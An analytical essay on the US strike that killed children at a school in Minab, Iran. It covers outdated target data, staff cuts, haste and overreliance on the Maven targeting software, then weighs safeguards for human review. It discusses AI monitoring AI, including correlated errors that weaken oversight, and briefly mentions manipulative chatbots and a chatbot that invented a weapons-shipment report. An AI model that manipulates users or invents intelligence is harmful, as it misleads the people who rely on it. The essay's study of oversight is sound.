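The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the school had been fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016 (Defense One, 2026). In September 2026, Bloomberg published an investigation based on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. According to the summary in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), commercial satellite images suggest that the separating walls and entrances were finished by 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

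According to a *Los Angeles Times* report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached the people choosing targets. People reviewed the building several times, but no one corrected the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years late, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing problems in 2020.

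In the last days of February 2026, Central Command received the order for an extensive assault and had to finalise its targets much faster than in earlier wars. Its records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Maven then recommended the site as a target for the first day, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which also draws on Bloomberg. Compiling a list of proposed targets now took minutes instead of hours.

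Officers still had chances to find the mistake. Reviewers normally look at planned targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). If something looks odd, they can request a pixel-by-pixel software comparison of old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone did so, or whether Central Command carried out formal target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target. American doctrine treats this vetting as optional, but a former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

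In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report from July, Cohen writes that senior commanders approved strikes in Iran despite warnings in the databases that intelligence about potential targets was severely out of date. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

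David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision on the attack. This fits Bloomberg's findings, which describe Maven as informing a human decision.

### The dead and the unpublished investigation

A United Nations fact-finding mission reported that the strike killed 157 people, including 123 children. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 182, made up of 168 children and 14 adults. A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* gives at least 175 deaths. The *Los Angeles Times* estimated that about 120 children had died. The UN mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of "making a civilian object the object of an ...".

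The American military knew early that it was probably responsible for the strike. It completed the first two stages of its usual damage assessment within a week, according to Cohen's sources. But by early July nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts normally review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. The sources called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike. A US official disagreed, telling CNN that a separate investigation by a general from outside Central Command had replaced the third stage.

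That general submitted findings in April. Cohen's sources say Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, although commanders were still choosing targets in Iran and could have used it. The 2019 note failed to reach the right people because two systems were not connected, but in this case, if the sources are right, Central Command itself kept useful information from officers who were checking targets.

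As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not published the report or announced a release date. Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections. Nearly everything known about the causes therefore comes from anonymous sources, some of whom may have wanted to shift the blame to another office, their commanders or the software.

### Old data, fewer people, haste or software

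The outdated database entry appears in every account of the Minab strike and explains why the school was on the target list. Without it, the strike would probably not have happened. Military experts told Albergotti that a site identified as a school would have come off the list. But old data was a familiar problem, and it does not explain why nobody took the school off the list. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. A US official told CNN that the failures behind the Minab strike went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

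Mistakes of this kind also happened long before Maven. In 1999, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after mistaking it for a Yugoslav military supply office. George Tenet, then the director of the CIA, told Congress that none of the databases used to check targets listed the embassy at its correct address, so checking one against another did not help. Crootof (2026), a law professor, compares Minab with two mistaken American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and the Kabul drone strike of 2021. Crootof blames the Pentagon rather than AI for Minab.

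Staff cuts probably removed one of the better chances of finding the error. According to Erfan's summary, the Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, on Defense Secretary Hegseth's orders. The team at Central Command had shrunk from ten people to one. No civilian-harm specialist looked at the Minab site before the strike.

If the team had two 12-hour days to check 1,000 targets, ten people sharing the work would have had about 14 minutes for each target, and one person would have had less than a minute and a half. In practice, such a team would concentrate on targets near homes, schools and hospitals. One person could have spent 14 minutes on each of 100 such targets, but would first have had to identify them. The target database did not list the school, though an ordinary commercial map might have. The specialists might still have missed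 it, even though their job was to look for people and buildings that a target list leaves out.

The shortage went beyond civilian protection. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the *Los Angeles Times* that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism. He said that in 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. He also said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

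If CNN's sources are right, the commanders knew that the data was old and went ahead because they wanted targets quickly, which is fairly strong evidence that haste contributed. That would be a deliberate choice rather than a tired analyst's oversight, and it would be a problem with or without AI. The United States and Israel also chose when to start the war, so the enemy had not imposed the deadline.

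This one accident can't establish Defense One's broader conclusion that Maven lets the process move faster than people can validate targets. The entry had been wrong for about ten years, and a slower process had not corrected it, even during long periods when nobody was in a hurry.

Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September made the general argument about speed, warning that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, but none from the Pentagon or Palantir. Their warning is worth taking seriously, but it doesn't come from people who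 reviewed the Minab target.

One of the witnesses came from Human Rights Watch. In June, its *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) had set out conditions for using such systems, including that their speed and scale stay within "the cognitive capacities of users" and that targeting systems not use unreliable data. Meeting only the first condition might not have been enough at Minab, because a reviewer with plenty of time could still have approved a wrong entry.

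Bloomberg's sources gave the most specific evidence of overreliance on AI. They said that some Central Command personnel trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that some expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about a site. It flagged nothing at Minab. If this account is accurate, those who expected warnings took the lack of one as a sign that the software had checked the data, which would be an error of omission and a clear example of automation bias.

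Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This may describe the company's responsibilities fairly, but it also supports the sources' account that some officers were relying on Maven for a check that Palantir did not consider its responsibility. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), Palantir later added a function to re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and Central Command tightened its procedures. Erfan takes the new function as a sign that the company was fixing the gap that had contributed to the strike. That is plausible, but a company may also add a safeguard after an accident that its product did not cause.

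Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, blamed the intelligence staff who compile target lists over decades. They said the staff had missed the changes in the satellite images and the public information about the school. Reuters had found the school in Iranian business listings. The sources added that the military mainly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, and that a fixed base would have come from the existing list. They thought software might have prevented the strike, because it can search more images and documents than people can.

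This account conflicts less with Bloomberg's than the headlines suggest. People could have made the wrong entry and left it in place, Maven could have recommended the site because of it, and people could then have approved the recommendation without checking further. Albergotti wrote in March, before CNN reported the ignored warnings and Bloomberg reported that staff had expected Maven to flag bad data. His argument that AI was unlikely to make this mistake also assumes that someone gave the software recent images or asked it to search the web, since otherwise it could have repeated an existing "naval facility" label.

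Erfan's headline, by contrast, puts too much of the blame on AI. The Pentagon has not publicly blamed AI, and the officials Bloomberg interviewed also cited staff cuts and outdated intelligence.

The strike might well have happened without Maven, since the site was already in the database and commanders were willing to use old intelligence. Maven may have mattered more by making a list of 1,000 targets possible. With a slower process, the command would probably have prepared fewer targets for the first day, and might have left this one out or checked it more closely. The public evidence can't show which of these would have happened.

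### More time with the same data

Another day of review would have helped only if reviewers had checked information outside the target database, since rereading the entry would have told them nothing new. This is consistent with the *Los Angeles Times* report that several reviews left the entry unchanged.

But the American military as a whole had better information than the entry contained, and some of it was public. The effect of extra time depends on which parts of that information reached the reviewer.

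| What the reviewer had | Likely effect of more time |
|---|---|
| The database entry alone | None |
| The entry and a warning that it was old | A chance to request new images or postpone the strike |
| The entry and recent satellite images | A good chance of noticing the school within minutes |
| The entry and the analyst's 2019 note | Little, because even a hurried reader would have seen the problem |

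By CNN's account, the commanders belong in the second row. They could not have learned from the warning that the building was a school, but it gave them a reason to look, and checking recent images would have been quick. On that account, accepting the target was overreliance on the database, whatever they thought of Maven.

The *New York Times* reported that the imagery used for the target was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The commercial image that showed the football pitch and playground markings was from 2018. If both dates are right, the military's image may already have shown the school, and a longer look at it could have saved the children. But that image may have been less clear or taken from a worse angle.

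The naval base would still have been there the next day, although its crews might have scattered or sent out their boats once the war had begun. Commanders could have held back only the targets with warnings about old data. The Pentagon has not said how many of the first day's targets had such warnings. If a few dozen did, the command could have spent another day checking them and still struck more than 900 others. If most did, commanders would have had to choose between making the opening attack much smaller, starting the war later, and assigning far more people to check the targets.

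## Ways to protect checking when time is short

If Central Command had held back only the targets with old data, it would have delayed those targets by a day and the rest not at all. Most measures that protect checking work similarly, by moving review time to the items where it helps most or by doing some of the checking before the deadline starts to run. Researchers have tested a few of these measures on civilians, mostly without a clock on the screen. The case for the others rests on arithmetic and past accidents.

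### Making officers think before they accept

An officer who writes down a judgement before seeing the software's answer has something to compare it with. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people think before they can accept a recommendation.

In the best-known test, Buçinca and colleagues (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021) asked 199 people to look at pictures of meals, find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. In some versions its suggestion appeared at once, with an explanation. In others, people had to ask for it, wait for it or give their own answer first. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64 per cent of the time if the suggestion appeared at once and 48 per cent of the time in the other versions.

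Forced thinking raised the share of people who found the right ingredient despite the bad advice from 8 to 27 per cent. But people working without AI got 49 per cent of the same questions right, so forced thinking recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. Across all the questions, people did no better with the forcing versions than with the simple ones. No forcing method clearly beat the others, so a short wait may work as well as a written answer. On the full task, which included choosing the replacement, forced thinking clearly reduced the harm from bad advice only for people who enjoy mental effort.

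In Swaroop and colleagues' first alien-medicine experiment, people under time pressure took 56 seconds per patient when they answered before seeing the AI's advice and 39 seconds when they saw the advice first. If a staff slowed down in the same proportion, it would get through about 420 items in the time it now spends on 600. Overreliance was 42 per cent among those who answered first and 56 per cent among those who saw the advice first. That gap was not statistically significant, but a gap of similar size in the second experiment was.

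Forced thinking can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, describes an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. None of the three forcing methods tested reduced the influence of biased AI advice. Swaroop and colleagues note that experts who have already worked out an answer may pay less attention to good advice. People also dislike the extra effort. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects users to abandon such tools in routine work, though professionals may put up with them when the stakes are high. If officers have to enter a decision before seeing the advice, one with forty targets to approve could type "yes" for all of them.

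A chief of staff doesn't have time to write a whole order before reading the AI's version, so for a long document, asking about the assumptions behind it is more practical. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans for five writing tasks, along with drafts based on the plans. Three of the plans had a planted error, such as a missing step. One group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan's steps, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither.

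The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental workload. Combining them with the what-if exercise brought no further benefit and may have done harm. Participants thought the what-if exercise was more helpful, so a headquarters that asks its officers which prompt they prefer may choose the less effective one.

For the order with the bridge, the question would be what the route assumes about the roads. Answering it might take a minute, and someone would have to check the engineers' file. But in the experiment, a language model wrote the assumption questions, and a model that has missed the bridge's weight limit may leave it out of the questions too.

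### Links and dates that shorten a check

Officers can verify a claim faster if the software shows its source and how old that source is. Suppose an order contains 40 claims that matter and an officer has ten minutes to check them. If finding the right file takes five minutes per claim, the officer can check two. If each claim links to the exact page and a check takes thirty seconds, the officer can check 20.

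Experiments on explanations support this approach, though they did not test military documents. *AI Watchdog* summarizes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and another 210 corrected spelling and grammar. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the AI gave a partial explanation than when it gave none, and fewer still when it gave a full one. A full explanation of a route probably helps because anyone can check it by adding up the parts, which a reviewer cannot do with a paragraph on why a route is "operationally sound."

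Software can insert the links, so most of the work is in organising the files beforehand. A link can also reassure an officer who never opens it, or lead to a page that does not support the claim. Requiring links can still help expose invented claims. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) mentions a special operations analyst whose chatbot wrongly reported that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. If the analyst's headquarters had required a working link to an intelligence report, the chatbot's claim would have had no link, or an invented one that someone could test by clicking it.

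Dates on data help only if someone acts on them. CNN's sources said commanders approved strikes in Iran despite warnings about old data. Links to sources also won't help a reviewer notice a clinic that was left out of the order.

### Giving the gravest items the most time

Suppose a headquarters has 3,600 minutes of reviewer time to check 600 items, and a mistake on any of 60 of them could kill civilians or friendly troops. If reviewers divide the time equally, each item gets six minutes. If they instead spend 30 minutes on each of those 60, they have 1,800 minutes left, or about 3.3 minutes for each of the other 540.

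Suppose the system is wrong on 5 per cent of items of each kind. Suppose also that a six-minute check catches 30 per cent of errors, as in the earlier examples, while a 30-minute check catches 80 per cent and a 3.3-minute check catches about 17 per cent.

| | Equal shares | More time for grave items |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per grave item | 6 | 30 |
| Minutes per other item | 6 | 3.3 |
| Errors missed on grave items, out of 3 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
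| Errors missed on other items, out of 27 | 18.9 | 22.5 |
| All errors missed | 21 | 23.1 |

Sorting lets through more errors in total but far fewer dangerous ones. The headquarters catches 1.5 more errors on grave items and 3.6 fewer on the others, so sorting is worthwhile if a grave error does more than 2.4 times as much harm as an ordinary one. An error that destroys a school easily exceeds that ratio when compared with one that delays a fuel delivery.

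Sorting can fail when an error makes a grave item look routine. A program that sorted targets by their database labels could have put the school in Minab among the routine ones. In the example, if all three grave items with errors are sorted as routine, each gets 3.3 minutes, and reviewers catch 0.5 of the three errors on average, compared with 0.9 if all items get equal time. If one of the three is correctly sorted as grave, the average rises to about 1.1, slightly better than with equal time.

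A headquarters can reduce this risk by sorting on information that does not come from the target file. According to Torpey, the school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. A computer could compare each target with a commercial map in seconds and send any target near a school to the long check, whatever its military label. Sorting by hand takes longer. At half a minute each, 600 items would take 300 of the 3,600 minutes. Reviewers can also do the long check on a few randomly chosen routine items, which over several weeks would show how often the sorting goes wrong.

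### Limiting the number of items

A cap limits reviewers to the number of items they have time to check properly. In the earlier example, six reviewers had time to check 180 items carefully. With a cap of 180, a headquarters that receives 600 items has to decide openly what to do with the other 420, instead of leaving the reviewers to get through them by reading faster.

The cap leaves those 420 items waiting. If the software delivers another 600 the next day, the backlog grows by another 420, and some of the waiting targets will have moved. A cap therefore works best when it also limits the software to as many proposals as the staff can check. The software's ranking would then matter more, because nobody would see the items it left out.

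The evidence for caps is indirect. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, says that officers have an "exceedingly small" window to review targets and that mistakes will follow. His expert opinion describes the problem but does not establish that a cap would solve it. The circuit-board experiment showed that spare time does not guarantee attention. People can also get round a cap by packaging twelve buildings as a single target. A cap based on the number of claims that need checking would be better than one based on the number of files, though harder to apply.

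### Checking the data before operations begin

Fixed targets are the easiest to check early. Checking 1,000 of them for 20 minutes each takes about 333 hours, or roughly a working week for ten people. The checks would take just as long during a war, but before the fighting starts, no launcher is about to fire while the analysts work.

Minab is the strongest case for this measure, since an ordinary satellite image could have shown the school years earlier. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". Lewis adds that an AI which simply copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors. A staff could likewise list the assumptions behind its plans, such as which bridges carry tanks and which units have fuel, and have someone confirm each one before the order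 is urgent.

Early checks go out of date, most quickly for people and vehicles. They also help only if the results reach the officers who need them. The analyst's 2019 note about Minab never reached those officers. Each early check therefore needs a named person to update the authoritative record and a date after which someone has to check again.

Officers can also prepare through training. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* reports that the cadets in the aircraft-identification study scored nearly twice as high as the public on knowledge of AI and were more likely to look at how confident the system was. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, thinks training to reduce automation bias could therefore work, but warns that the cadets are probably not representative of the military. The study did not compare trained with untrained cadets,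 so it is unclear how much the training contributed. Training takes no time during the decision itself, so it is worth trying on weaker evidence than a measure that slows every check.

### Planting known errors

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warns that doctors may miss the few mistakes that a very accurate AI makes. A headquarters can plant errors in AI advice to give reviewers something to find and to measure how often they find it.

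Adding 12 false items to a list of 600 takes 72 minutes at six minutes each, or 2 per cent of the review time. One day's result gives only a rough estimate of the share of errors that reviewers catch. If the true share is 30 per cent, the estimate has a standard error of about 13 percentage points with 12 planted errors, and about five with 100 planted over several weeks. The headquarters can decide in advance what to do if the detection rate falls too low. Software companies do something similar with an error budget, under which a service that fails more than an agreed amount gets no new releases until engineers have fixed the cause. A staff could likewise accept fewer targets each day until detection recovers.

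Planted errors carry a risk that doesn't exist in a laboratory, because an aircraft might attack a false target if a reviewer approves it while the person who planted it is off duty. It is safer to use copies of old target lists, or to have the software withdraw a planted item automatically before anyone can assign a weapon to it. Reviewers may also learn what the planted errors look like, as people did in the visual-search experiment.

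Real mistakes provide another measure, but only if someone goes back to look for them. Lewis considers the failure to do this the biggest gap, because a military that does not assess the effects of operations involving AI can't tell whether its tools make things better or worse.

### Letting a reviewer stop the clock

Reviewers need a way to hold a doubtful item near the deadline without delaying the rest. The simplest rule is to take any item with an open question off the list and let the others go ahead. If reviewers hold 2 per cent of a list of 600 targets for an hour each, 12 targets are an hour late and the other 588 are on time.

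The customary law of war already requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes clear that the target is not military, as Brian Hudson notes in the commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). But a hurried reviewer usually has only a doubt, and a junior officer may not want to explain a doubt to a general. The power to stop an attack is more likely to last if the headquarters treats a hold as normal, records who overrides it and asks that person for a reason. A commander could still override every hold, which is how the warnings at Minab failed if CNN's sources are right.

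Hudson proposes a larger version, in which credible evidence of grave civilian harm would suspend use of the AI system in comparable missions until an independent review had examined the data and approvals. This would not have prevented Minab, but it might have prevented a similar incident afterward. It could also deprive units of a useful tool because of an accident that an old database would have caused even without the AI system, so the review would have to be quick.

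### A second AI as checker

A second AI can read a forty-page order and all its attachments in minutes, and it does not get bored. In the test with errors planted in psychology papers, the best single system caught 71 out of 100. A machine may well be better than a tired officer at finding contradictions between documents, such as two battalions assigned to one road at the same hour.

Using a second AI to check the first still takes up officers' time. If it wrongly questions 5 per cent of the 570 correct items on a list of 600, someone has to look into about 28 false alarms. At six minutes each, that takes nearly three hours. An officer who gets used to dismissing false alarms may also dismiss a real one.

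The bigger weakness is that AI systems tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as models improve. Using a different company's model may not solve this, because *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that errors were about as correlated between models from different providers as between models from the same one. The average correlation among ten AI judges was 0.21, on a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. By the usual formula for averaging correlated measurements, ten such judges provide about as much evidence as three or four independent ones, and adding more would never provide as much as five.

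A different kind of AI may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of automated judge. Even at high effort, the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one such judge, and combining the two types gained little. The AI in this study answered questions or graded written work, so the figures may differ for military orders.

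A checking system is likely to miss more errors if it shares the first system's data than if it shares its habits of reasoning. Suppose 30 of the 600 items are wrong, 20 because of bad records and ten because the first system reasoned badly. If the checker uses the same records and catches 70 per cent of the errors it has the evidence to detect, it will catch seven of the ten reasoning errors and none of the 20 record errors, so 23 errors will pass. If it also has recent images and other outside sources that contradict the bad records, it will catch 21 of the 30, and nine will pass. At Minab, a second model with access only to the target database would have found the site listed as a "military facility" and confirmed that label.

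Citing Bloomberg's investigation, Torpey reports that after the strike Palantir added features to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target, both for reasons to drop it and for mistakes that officers overlooked. The features have reportedly caught some anomalies, but nobody has published how many they missed or how many of their warnings were false.

The Yeshiva World, a news site that draws partly on Bloomberg, reports dozens of changes to Maven at Central Command, along with stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. The command also added more open-source intelligence, which is public information such as websites and commercial maps. This is probably the most useful change, because it gives the checker evidence from outside the target database.

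Maven still can't correct the authoritative databases. If it recognises a school, the wrong entry stays in the database until a person changes it, and other programs can read it again. Bloomberg's sources described a belief that Maven will warn officers about bad data, and the new features could strengthen it. Officers who hear that the software now re-examines targets have another reason not to do so themselves. Before relying on these features, Central Command could plant old or false records among its training targets and count how many of them Maven flags.

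### What the rules require

The main legal rules on verification do not specify how long it must take. Customary law requires armed forces to take all feasible precautions to verify a target, and what is feasible depends partly on the time available. The UN mission that examined Minab applied a standard of this kind. It concluded, in a passage Torpey quotes, that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. An attacker that chose the day of the attack will find it hard to argue that it lacked time to verify.

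American practice leaves more to the commander. According to Hudson, no US rule requires the military to pause an AI system after grave civilian harm. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027, as it stood in July, would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that influence planning, target development and recommendations to strike, but it would not automatically pause a system after an accident. The Red Cross recommends reviews after operations, and retesting or suspending a system when doubts arise about its reliability or legality. Human Rights Watch comes closest to addressing review time, with its condition that a system's speed and scale stay within what its users can mentally handle.

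A legal minimum of, say, ten minutes per target would be easy to audit, but reviewers could satisfy it just by waiting. Ten minutes would also be too long to wait before intercepting a missile, and too short to check a strike on an apartment building. A rule that specified what evidence reviewers must check would be harder to evade. It could require them to open an image less than 30 days old before approving any fixed target. That might take two minutes, and the software could record whether they had opened the image.

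### Whether added checks give up the initiative

One serious objection from commanders is that every added check loses some of the speed that Admiral Cooper credited to AI. An opponent who knows that American staffs pause for half an hour can plan to move in that time. If a launcher survives because an officer was still answering questions about assumptions, it may be used to kill people on the commander's own side.

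The objection is weaker for targets that cannot move, such as the naval base at Minab, and most of the measures above would have applied to targets like these. If 30 officers each check two grave items for half an hour apiece, they can cover 60 items in an hour, before the operation begins. For a launcher about to fire, a staff can agree in advance on one or two checks it will always make, and skip the others.

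The war also gives some reason to doubt that the number of targets struck mattered most. By July, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites, Cooper was telling Washington that the target list "had been mostly exhausted", and in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Early strikes may have prevented many attacks, so the war's disappointing course does not prove that fast approvals were useless. But a force that had mostly run out of targets within five months could probably have taken an extra day to check a few dozen of them.
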